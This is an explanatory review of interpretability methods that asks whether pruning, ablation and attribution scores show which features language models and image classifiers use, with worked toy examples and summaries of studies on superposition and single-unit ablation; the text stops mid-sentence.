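# Do pruned or attribution-selected neurons reveal the features a neural network uses?

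## Neurons, features, attribution and pruning

Interpretability research studies which properties of an input a trained neural network represents and how the network turns them into an output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined five language models that are small by present standards, yet each has between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A researcher who wants to explain one behaviour therefore has to choose which neurons to study. Some researchers prune the network, deleting neurons while trying to keep the behaviour intact, and study those that remain. Others compute an attribution, a score that estimates how much each neuron contributed to a chosen output, and study the highest-scoring neurons. Both groups commonly treat the selected neurons as the features the network uses.

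That last step is open to doubt because neurons and features need not match one to one. Anthropic (2023) called neurons the most natural computational unit of a network but a poor unit for human understanding, because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. By contrast, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neurons in one recent language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata adds that the figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

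### The neuron

Current language models are transformers. For every token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. First an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token separately. The neurons discussed here are the hidden units in the middle of the MLP block.

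In the older design a neuron has an input vector *u* and an output vector *v*. Write *x* for the residual stream as it enters the block. The neuron takes the dot product of *u* and *x*, which is large when the two point in similar directions, and passes it through a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero:

a = ReLU(u · x)

The number *a* is the neuron's activation. The neuron adds *a* times *v* to the residual stream. Training fixes *v*, so only the amount of *v* added varies between inputs.

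Newer models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen give each neuron a third vector, the gate *g*. The activation becomes

a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, draw out a consequence that matters for anyone who ranks neurons: a gated neuron can be strongly active in either direction. Suppose g · x is 3, so that Swish gives about 2.86. If u · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds *v* to the stream 5.7 times over. If u · x is −2, the neuron subtracts the same amount. One neuron can thus push the output in opposite directions on different inputs.

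It also matters where in the MLP block one measures neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, so the hidden units form a privileged basis, meaning that they have a special status that arbitrary directions in the same space lack. The coordinates of the block's output, after all the *v* vectors have been summed, have no such status. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier work often used those output coordinates as the "neurons" it compared with learned features, which put neurons at a disadvantage.

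### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

There is no agreed definition of a feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, call features the basic units of a network's representation, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. To follow the experiments, it is enough to treat a feature as a property of the input that the network represents and can use, such as "this text is in French", whether or not any single neuron represents it. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated ones. The textbook example of a polysemantic neuron is a unit in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

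Superposition is the best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons. It assumes that each feature has its own direction in the hidden space, and that the hidden vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space with 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. If a network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others.

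*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show that features can overlap with little error when they are rare and the readout is nonlinear. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single hidden number h = f₁ − f₂. Applying ReLU to h recovers the first feature, and applying it to −h recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, both are present on one input in 10,000, and the readout captures about 99% of the variation in each feature. The best linear readout captures only half, however rare the features are.

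Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. For example, if one neuron carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and another carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2, both respond to both features. The feature directions are only rotated by 45°, so they remain at right angles, and adding or subtracting the two activations and dividing by √2 recovers each feature exactly. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, not by how neurons respond.

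The rotated pair shows how pruning can mislead. Deleting the first neuron leaves one that carries only the sum of the two features, so it doesn't represent either feature on its own. If the features are independent and have equal variance, a linear readout from the remaining neuron captures half the variance in each, so the deletion damages both equally.

Bereska and Gavves list noise during training as another route to polysemanticity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, encourages a network to keep redundant copies, and this can spread one feature across several neurons. The arithmetic a network performs can have a similar effect. A network can multiply two quantities by squaring their sum and their difference, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. A neuron that helps compute the first square responds when either quantity is large, so it looks polysemantic to someone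 who expects one neuron for *x* and another for *y*.

A neuron may seem to respond to unrelated things because people have no ready word for the one property it tracks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, note that a neuron's label can depend on what one counts as a single concept. Cammarata, who disputes that superposition caused the classic examples, proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to new inputs during training through their links to earlier ones. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last inputs look unrelated to anyone who has not seen the step between them.

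### Pruning and ablation

The word "pruning" covers several operations. In weight pruning, the experimenter sets individual connections to zero. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviews work in which networks kept a very small fraction of their weights with little or no loss of performance, sometimes after further training. The neurons may all remain, each with fewer connections. Neuron pruning permanently removes a whole hidden unit, including its input and output vectors. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes activation pruning, in which the experimenter keeps the most strongly activated neurons in a layer on each token and sets the rest to zero for that token only. A neuron set to zero on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so a finding that a model runs on a small share of its activations does not imply that the other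 neurons could be removed permanently.

A neuron can carry information about the input even if removing it does no harm. Räuker and colleagues distinguish prunable neurons, which an experimenter can delete without other changes, from redundant ones, which can be removed only by adjusting the remaining weights. For example, if two neurons have identical input vectors, their activations are always equal, so they carry the same information about the input. An experimenter can still delete one without changing what the network computes, by replacing the other's output vector with the sum of the two.

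Researchers ablate a neuron to measure the effect of deleting it. They replace its activation with another value, run the network, and see what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation uses the neuron's average over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random. A related method, counterfactual ablation, takes the value from a matched input that differs only in the respect under study, such as a sentence with a singular subject instead of a plural one.

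The choice between zero and mean ablation matters most for neurons whose activations are rarely near zero. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 4.8 and 5.2. Mean ablation removes only the small variation between inputs, while zero ablation also removes the constant 5, on which later layers may depend. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models whose units had average activations very close to zero. In GPT-2, where averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

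Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why ablation can overstate a component's importance. Experimenters replace an activation to measure the effect of deleting its information, but the new value can also mislead later layers by imitating a different input or conflicting with information elsewhere in the network, which they call spoofing. To limit spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. They tested it in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must identify which of two people received something. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean, so most of the importance measured by those three methods came from the replacement value. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so these proportions may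 not hold for single neurons.

Comparisons between groups of neurons may be more robust than the absolute numbers. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the neurons with the highest attribution for one domain hurt that domain more than others under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation. Li and Subramani add a useful control, a random set of the same size drawn from outside the selected group, because removing any large set of parts reduces a network's capacity.

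### Attribution

Ablating neurons one at a time takes a separate run of the network for each. Attribution gets an estimate for all of them at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. Let *m* be the output of interest, for example the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The first-order attribution of a neuron is

score = a × ∂m/∂a

For a nonzero baseline, the formula uses the difference between *a* and the baseline instead of *a*. The formula comes from treating *m* as linear in *a*. If *m* were linear, the score would exactly equal the effect of ablation.

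A single nonlinearity can make the attribution score, activation times slope, a poor estimate of the effect of zero ablation. Suppose a later unit caps a neuron's influence, so that m = 1 − ReLU(1 − a). The output rises with *a* until *a* reaches 1, then stays flat. When *a* is 2, the output is 1 and the slope is 0, so the score is 2 × 0 = 0, even though zero ablation removes the entire output, lowering it from 1 to 0. The score can also be too high. If the later unit applies a threshold instead of a cap, with m = ReLU(a − 3), an activation of 4 gives an output of 1 and a score of 4, four times the true effect.

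Suppose the capped neuron is split into two, A and B, each with activation 1, and the cap applies to their sum. Both score 0. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, because the other still brings the sum to 1, but deleting both takes the output to 0. A researcher who prunes one neuron at a time, starting with A, will discard it as useless and then find B indispensable. Starting with B gives the reverse, so the order of pruning determines which neuron survives, even though both had the same function.

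Later methods fix some of these problems. Integrated gradients averages the slope from the baseline to the actual activation, which gives the correct 1 in the first capped example. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones when it computes the gradient. But the two methods often select different neurons. Li and Subramani compared RelP with a variant of integrated gradients across six tasks and five models, and found that both methods selected only about 16% of the neurons that either one selected for a task.

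The highest-scoring neurons also differ from one example to the next. When Li and Subramani listed the top 10% of neurons for each example, those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of about 4% of each example's list. Ablating these recurring neurons still damaged most tasks more than ablating random neurons did, so the scores did carry some information about which neurons matter. But a high score on one prompt is weak evidence about how the model handles the task in general.

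### Four questions in the word "reveal"

The claim that a selected neuron reveals a feature can mean at least four things: that we know what makes the neuron fire, that we know what it adds to the output, that the behaviour depends on it, or that it represents the whole feature. A neuron can meet any one of these criteria and fail another.

A neuron's top-activating examples are the inputs from a large collection on which it responds most strongly. They show what makes the neuron fire, though only as well as the collection allows, as Räuker and colleagues note, and they do not show what the activation does later in the network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it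 concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The inputs that activate the neuron seem unrelated, and an automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

A neuron's output vector determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) examines this vector by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each word in the vocabulary. The highest and lowest scores show which words the neuron promotes and suppresses. Attribution also measures a neuron's contribution, but reduces it to one number for one chosen output, so a neuron that promotes "John" and a neuron that suppresses every rival of "John" can get the same score. We also can't infer the output vector from what makes the neuron fire. Gerstner and Schütze found in 12 models that neurons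 in the early-middle layers tend to reinforce the direction they respond to, and that neurons in later layers tend more towards removing it.

Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a neuron, though the result holds only for the inputs tested and the replacement value chosen. First-order attribution estimates the effect of ablation with less compute. Pruning tests whether the remaining neurons are sufficient together, which doesn't show that each is necessary. For example, either neuron A or neuron B is enough on its own, so neither is necessary. Arora and colleagues test for both sufficiency and necessity. They ablate everything outside the selected set to see whether the behaviour persists, then ablate the set itself to see whether the behaviour collapses.

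None of the three methods shows that a neuron holds the whole feature. A behaviour may need a neuron that carries only a tenth of a feature, or one that carries parts of five. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which suggests that a single neuron seldom holds a fact alone. A successful intervention can also mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which altering a chosen direction changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway rather than by acting through the pathway that carried the feature.

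A direct test would measure how well the feature can be recovered from the neuron alone, and how much of it remains in the rest of the network after the neuron is removed. Both measurements require knowing what the features are. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so the cleanest evidence comes from small networks whose features the experimenter chose beforehand.

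## Small networks whose features are known in advance

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress a list of numbers and then rebuild it. Each number in the input *x* is one feature. It is zero with a probability that the experimenter sets, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A weight matrix *W* turns *x* into a shorter hidden vector, h = Wx, and the network rebuilds the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is the transpose of *W* and *b* is a list of learned constants. The direction of feature *i* in the hidden space is column *i* of *W*, written Wᵢ, so it can be read directly from the weights.

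When every feature was present on every input, the trained network represented only the most important features, as many as it had hidden dimensions. As features became rarer, it represented more features than it had dimensions, using overlapping directions.

### Feature dimensionality and capacity

To measure how much space each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

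Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature *i*. The denominator adds up how far all the features, including *i* itself, extend along feature *i*'s direction. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and one the network has not learned has a dimensionality of 0. If two features point in opposite directions and overlap with nothing else, each has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

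In networks with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions of a dimension: 1/2 for features in opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The fractions in each group add up to the number of dimensions it occupies. For example, a triangle lies in a plane, and its three features take up 3 × 2/3 = 2 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues warn that this neat geometry may be partly specific to their toy model.

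Scherlis and colleagues studied the same quantity under the name capacity. Shi and colleagues show that the two definitions agree, and that the capacities of all features sum to at most the number of hidden dimensions. So 400 features represented in a 30-dimensional layer average at most 0.075 of a dimension each. Shi and colleagues add that capacity is purely geometric. It does not determine how accurately a decoder can recover a feature, or whether later layers use it.

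### What happens when a neuron is removed

Consider a layer with two neurons and three features, where the first number in each pair is the feature's weight on neuron 1 and the second its weight on neuron 2:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (0, 1)
- C = (0.71, 0.71)

A and B are at right angles, and each has a squared overlap of 0.5 with C. The dimensionality of A is therefore 1/(1 + 0 + 0.5) = 2/3, and B's is the same. C overlaps with both, so its dimensionality is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2.

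Removing neuron 1 deletes feature A but leaves B intact, although the two had the same dimensionality. It also halves C. A later layer can read C by taking the dot product of the activations with C's direction. When only C is present, at strength 1, each neuron contributes 0.5 to this readout, so the removal reduces it from 1 to 0.5. The same readout for B, using B's direction, still gives 1.

The remaining neuron still carries B's full signal, but B is harder to identify. The neuron's activation equals the strength of B plus 0.71 times the strength of C, so an activation of 0.71 could come from either B at strength 0.71 or C at full strength. Before the removal, the two cases differed in neuron 1, which was active for C and inactive for B.

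Dimensionality cannot predict this damage because it depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, and rotating all the features together changes neither. After a 45° rotation, the features are A = (0.71, 0.71), B = (−0.71, 0.71) and C = (0, 1). Their dimensionalities are still 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, but removing neuron 1 now halves A and B and leaves C unchanged.

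Predicting the effect of removing a neuron requires knowing the neuron's share of each feature. This share is the feature's squared weight on that neuron divided by the feature's squared length. In the original arrangement, neuron 1 had all of feature A, half of C and none of B.

We can add a third neuron to the original pair. A, B and C each have a weight of 0.1 on it, and a rare feature R has a weight of 1 on it and no weight on the other two neurons. Removing neuron 3 deletes 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of each of A, B and C, and all of R.

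Common tests of importance could easily miss this. If A, B and C are each present at full strength on 10% of inputs and R on 0.01%, neuron 3 has an average activation of about 0.03, compared with 0.17 for each of the other two neurons. A test on 1,000 random inputs has a roughly 90% chance of including no example of R, in which case removing neuron 3 would cause almost no measured damage. Yet R has a dimensionality of 0.97, the highest of the four features.

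### What "low-dimensionality neuron" could mean

The phrase "low-dimensionality neuron" suggests a neuron that carries little of the representation, so an experimenter could remove it without much harm to the network. Whether that is true depends on what carrying "little" of the representation means.

**The neuron carries few features.** Removing it affects few features but may destroy them. In the extreme case, the neuron carries one feature that no other neuron carries. That feature has a dimensionality of 1, so under this reading the "low-dimensionality" neurons tend to be those whose features have the highest dimensionality. Removal is certain to be harmless only if the neuron carries no features.

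**The neuron holds a small share of every feature.** Removing the neuron should weaken every feature slightly, and later layers may compensate. Adler and Shavit (2024) design networks that assign each feature to a random set of neurons in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. To read a feature, the network averages the activations of that feature's neurons and counts the feature as present if the average is above one half. If a feature has 40 neurons, each with activation 1 when it is present, deleting ten of them lowers the average to 0.75 and the feature still counts as present. Deleting 21 lowers it to 0.475, so the feature no longer counts as present unless interference from other features raises the average above one half. Pruning could therefore seem harmless until many neurons are gone and then cause sudden losses.

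The condition "every feature" matters too. Neuron 3 holds a small share of A, B and C, so an experimenter who did not know about R would put it in this category.

When a neuron's features share their directions heavily, they have low dimensionality, and removing the neuron can damage several at once or make them impossible to tell apart. For example, P = (1, 0.2) and Q = (1, 0.1) point in almost the same direction. Removing neuron 1 takes away nearly all of both. Neuron 2 holds only about 4% of P and 1% of Q, but telling them apart requires comparing its activation with neuron 1's. Without neuron 2, P and Q have identical effects. Their dimensionalities are about 0.5 both before and after its removal, so the formula does not show the loss.

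Training can produce neurons that respond to almost everything. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix, then trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recover the features. On average, eight features were present at a time. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same error with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one feature. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron.

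Even very monosemantic networks contained a band of about 64 neurons that responded to many features. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together mainly implement a linear function that adjusts the network's confidence in its output. So a neuron whose activity looks like diffuse background can be part of a joint computation, and the effect of removing it alone may be a poor predictor of the effect of removing the whole band. Another group of neurons had small weights and contributed little to the output, and Jermyn and colleagues did not know what they were for.

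Five features in the same network had two monosemantic neurons each. Jermyn and colleagues found that the pairs were not redundant, though an experimenter might mistake the second neuron for a spare copy. Together, the two neurons separate real occurrences of a feature from interference that resembles it, and then recover the strength of the real ones.

The equal errors also limit what we can learn about pruning from performance. If networks with very different neurons can perform equally well, a pruned network that regains its accuracy after further training may have reorganised its features during that training.

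### Pruning a network with known features

In the bachelor's thesis *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, Plettscher tested directly whether pruning makes the remaining neurons more polysemantic. Plettscher expected it to, because fewer neurons would have to represent the same features.

The experiments used synthetic data from two helper networks. The hidden neurons of the first defined the features, and its output gave the correct answer for each example. The second compressed the feature values into a smaller set of numbers, which became the input of the network under study. The simplest experiment had 32 features, each present about 30% of the time. The network under study received 10 numbers, passed them through hidden layers of 128 and 32 neurons, and had to predict two numbers.

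Plettscher counts a feature as represented by a neuron if its presence substantially changes the neuron's activation in either direction. A narrower definition would require the feature to activate the neuron, and would miss features that suppress it. The formal test is whether the absolute rate of change of the activation with respect to the feature exceeds a threshold. To avoid choosing a threshold, Plettscher measured a neuron's polysemanticity as

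P = (sum of the absolute rates of change for all features) / (largest of them)

A neuron that responds equally to two features and to nothing else scores 2. Neuron 3 in the earlier example scores 1.3 because its response to R is much larger than its other responses. For ReLU networks, where the rates vary from input to input, Plettscher estimated them with integrated gradients, starting from an input with no features.

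To prune a network, Plettscher ranked the neurons in all hidden layers by the average absolute size of their input weights, deleted the lowest-ranked ones, and trained the smaller network again. The largest cuts removed about 70% of the network's parameters. Plettscher also ran each experiment on a version of the network trained with a dropout rate of 0.5.

| Experiment | Features | Polysemanticity after pruning, without dropout | With dropout |
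|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | 32 | No significant change | Small decrease, no clear trend |
| Linear 2 | 64 | Increase of over 5%, with large swings | Slight decrease |
| ReLU 1 | 16 | No significant change at the largest cuts | No significant change at the largest cuts |
| ReLU 2 | 32 | Decrease of about 5% | Decrease of 11% |
| ReLU 3 | 64 | Decrease | No clear trend |
| ReLU 4 | 128 | Decrease | Decrease |

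Plettscher calls the result inconclusive but notes that polysemanticity tended to be lower in some cases. The one clear increase is hard to interpret because polysemanticity in that experiment fell by about 7% between two neighbouring pruning levels, more than the overall rise. Plettscher suggests that pruning may have removed neurons whose features mattered little for the task, so the remaining neurons did not have to represent those features.

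That explanation fits the design of the task, because the networks only had to predict two numbers and could do so without keeping every feature separate. The decreases might also have simpler causes. Deleting neurons that are more polysemantic than the rest lowers the average even if the remaining neurons don't change. Further training can also shift the average. In the third ReLU experiment, the initial training alone raised polysemanticity by about 6% without dropout and lowered it by about 19% with dropout, and both changes are at least as large as the effects of pruning.

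Plettscher also defines a version of feature dimensionality for single neurons. It divides the neuron's absolute rate of change for one feature by the sum of these rates for all features. For any neuron that responds to something, these fractions add up to 1. A neuron with weights of 0.1 on three features gets the same values as one with weights of 1 on all three, so the measure cannot identify neurons that respond weakly overall. Plettscher did not use it to choose which neurons to delete, so the thesis does not test whether neurons that are low-dimensional in this sense can be removed without loss.

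Instead, Plettscher used the measure to check how well a whole network represents the features. For each feature, the fractions are added up across all neurons and the sum is capped at 1. The score is the average of these capped sums over all features. The unpruned networks scored between 0.95 and 0.99, but this is a weak check when neurons greatly outnumber features. The first linear network had 160 hidden neurons and 32 features. If all 160 neurons were identical and responded equally to every feature, the fractions for each feature would add up to 160/32 = 5, which is capped at 1. The network would then get a perfect score even though it couldn't tell any two features apart.

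Adding neurons to that network could not have given every feature its own dimension. The network received the 32 features compressed into 10 numbers, and a linear network cannot expand 10 numbers into more than 10 independent dimensions. By the capacity bound, the features share at most 10 dimensions, an average of 0.31 each.

### Spare neurons and redundant copies

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues review work by Lecomte and colleagues on this incidental polysemanticity. The random starting weights can link several features to the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that encourages sparse activations can then preserve the arrangement. In such a network, deleting a shared neuron would destroy several features at once even though other neurons are unused.

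Redundancy has the opposite effect, because a feature with copies on several neurons can survive the loss of any one of them. Dropout encourages such copies, but Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that it appears to reduce superposition.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's hidden activations. This is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active items from a larger learned list of features. They then calculated each learned feature's share of the total activation, pᵢ, and combined the shares into a number of "effective features":

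F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F, the effective number of features, is 4 when four features have equal shares of the activation. If one feature has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means that the network represents more features, by this count, than it has neurons. On toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with one calculated directly from the weights.

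In the dropout experiment, Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three parity tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among four chosen bits was odd or even. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The drop was largest in narrow networks.

Bereska and colleagues propose that copying a feature across several neurons leaves room for fewer features. On this account, dropout can increase polysemanticity while reducing superposition. For example, four neurons could carry two features with weights (2, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1, 2). Every neuron responds to both features, yet there are half as many features as neurons. Neurons 1 and 3 have the same weights, as do 2 and 4, so both features can still be recovered if any single neuron is lost.

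The paper describes the experiment as exploratory and does not check how individual features were copied. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may never have learned some of the missing features. Still, the proposed split between redundancy and superposition matters for pruning, because deleting a neuron that carries a copied feature is harmless only while another copy remains.

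In another experiment in the same paper, Bereska and colleagues took small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, including some compiled directly from human-written programs, and compressed their residual streams into fewer and fewer dimensions. The compiled program for reversing a sequence used 45 dimensions, but the models settled at about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. Once the number of dimensions fell to the number of effective features, further compression made performance decline and then collapse, and the models did not move into superposition. The researchers think this is because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so overlapping features would constantly interfere. The compression used a learned matrix that can mix all the dimensions, so the result does not show that an experimenter could have deleted the same number of individual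 neurons.

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) did roughly the reverse of neuron pruning, spreading a fixed number of nonzero weights over more neurons. Their results help explain why Plettscher may not have seen the expected rise in polysemanticity. In their basic task, the network had to detect whether any of eight features was present. Each feature was present when four particular inputs were all true. A network with eight hidden neurons reached 78.7% accuracy.

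Kong and colleagues then split each neuron into two, gave each half a different part of the original inputs, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept the four inputs of each feature together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random. In a wider set of these experiments, splitting neurons also increased the total capacity of the features, calculated with the formula above. The benefit shrank as the original network became wider.

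The network in the basic task had one hidden neuron per feature, whereas Plettscher's unpruned networks had five or six. Pruning may therefore have removed spare neurons in Plettscher's experiments without forcing features to share the remaining ones. Kong and colleagues did not remove neurons from a trained network, so this comparison does not test that explanation.

### A lower limit on the number of neurons

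A network has to compute new features from old ones as well as store them, and computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. When few features are present at a time, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit prove that, for certain families of tasks, the number of features a layer can compute grows no faster than roughly the square of its width.

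In the main example, each input is a feature that is either present or absent, and at most two are present at a time. Each output is the AND of two inputs, so it is present only when both inputs are. A task is an ordered list of *m* such outputs. A single network design must be able to perform every task in the family, with only its weights changing between tasks.

The proof for a network that makes no errors is a counting argument. Different tasks need different settings of the weights. The same *m* outputs can come in *m*! orders, so there are at least *m*! tasks, and the weights must contain at least log₂(*m*!) bits. This number of bits grows in proportion to *m* log *m*. A layer that connects *n* neurons to *n* neurons has *n*² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, *n* must therefore grow at least as fast as the square root of *m* log *m*.

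For a million outputs, log₂(m!) is about 18.5 million bits. A network with two n × n weight matrices and 8 bits per weight stores 16n² bits, ignoring biases, so it needs at least 1,075 neurons per layer. The limit grows at the same rate even if the network is allowed to give wrong answers on a fixed fraction, below one half, of a specified set of inputs. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, with a number of neurons proportional to √m × log m.

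This limits how far a network can be pruned while still being able to perform every task in such a family. The maximum number of computed features is proportional to n²/log n, so cutting every layer from 1,000 neurons to 500 lowers the maximum by about 72%. A network that already computed close to the maximum would lose features, whichever neurons the experimenter removed.

The limit's meaning for any particular trained network is much less clear. It applies to a design that must handle a whole family of tasks, and a single task can be far simpler. For example, if every output is the AND of two neighbouring inputs, listed in order, one short rule describes the entire task. Shi and colleagues caution that applying the limit to pruning would require showing that the model's task and parameter count meet the proof's assumptions. Adler and Shavit note that real features are not simply present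 or absent, and that their sharpest limits depend on the outputs coming in a fixed order. The limit also does not identify which features a pruned network would lose.

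## Image classifiers with single units removed or traced

An ordinary image classifier learns features that nobody chose beforehand. But every test image has a correct class, so researchers can remove a neuron and see which classes the network then recognizes less accurately.

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional. Each layer contains filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the output of the layer below. A filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position. Researchers usually treat a filter and its map as one neuron, and ablate it by setting the whole map to zero.

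### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured this class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that is active for only one class scores 1, and a neuron with the same average for every class scores 0.

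Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons one at a time in a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (1,000 classes). A neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage its removal did. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective neurons did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand a network through its most selective neurons may be misleading.

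The study used zero ablation because replacing activations with their mean did more damage in the CIFAR-10 network. One would expect zeroing a neuron to do more damage if its activation usually stays around 5. But many ReLU neurons output zero on most images, and mean replacement may have done more damage because it makes them slightly active on every image.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran similar ablations but also recorded the accuracy for each class. One of their networks, an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, had a neuron that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

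Every class had the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A fall of 23 points in one class lowers that average by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and overall accuracy by 0.14 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

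Averaging over classes makes selective neurons look unimportant. Removing a neuron that responds only to waterfalls can do little harm to other classes, while removing a less selective neuron that lowers accuracy by 1 point in every class does about seven times as much damage to the average. The two papers' results are therefore compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective neurons did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-affected class. Pruning by overall accuracy would delete the waterfall neuron early, just as a test on 1,000 random inputs would miss the rare feature R in the three-neuron example.

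Deleting a neuron affects accuracy on 365 classes, so a large drop on the worst-hit class could occur by chance. To check this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, deleted one coordinate, and rotated back. Removing an arbitrary direction in this way caused a smaller drop on the worst-hit class than removing a neuron did, so the specialisation belongs at least partly to the neurons. The class a neuron matters to most is also fairly predictable. A simple classifier, trained on neurons from three copies of the network and using only their selectivity, predicted this class correctly for 38% of neurons in two other copies, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

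No class depended on one neuron alone. When Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons that mattered most to a given class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. Training with dropout in the layer containing these neurons spread the information about each class over more neurons, so single removals did much less damage. The network trained with dropout was 2 points less accurate than the one trained without it.

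Redundant copies of a feature can make a network look robust until the experimenter has removed enough neurons. Morcos and colleagues trained digit networks with dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.3, some on the correct labels and some on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. All of them tolerated the loss of about as many neurons as dropout had switched off in training. Beyond that point, the memorising networks lost accuracy much faster. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also describes features with redundant copies in several neurons. It reports that some neurons mattered to most classes, some to particular classes, and some to none.

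### Training against selectivity

Ablation shows what a trained network depends on, but another network might do the same task without such neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They minimised

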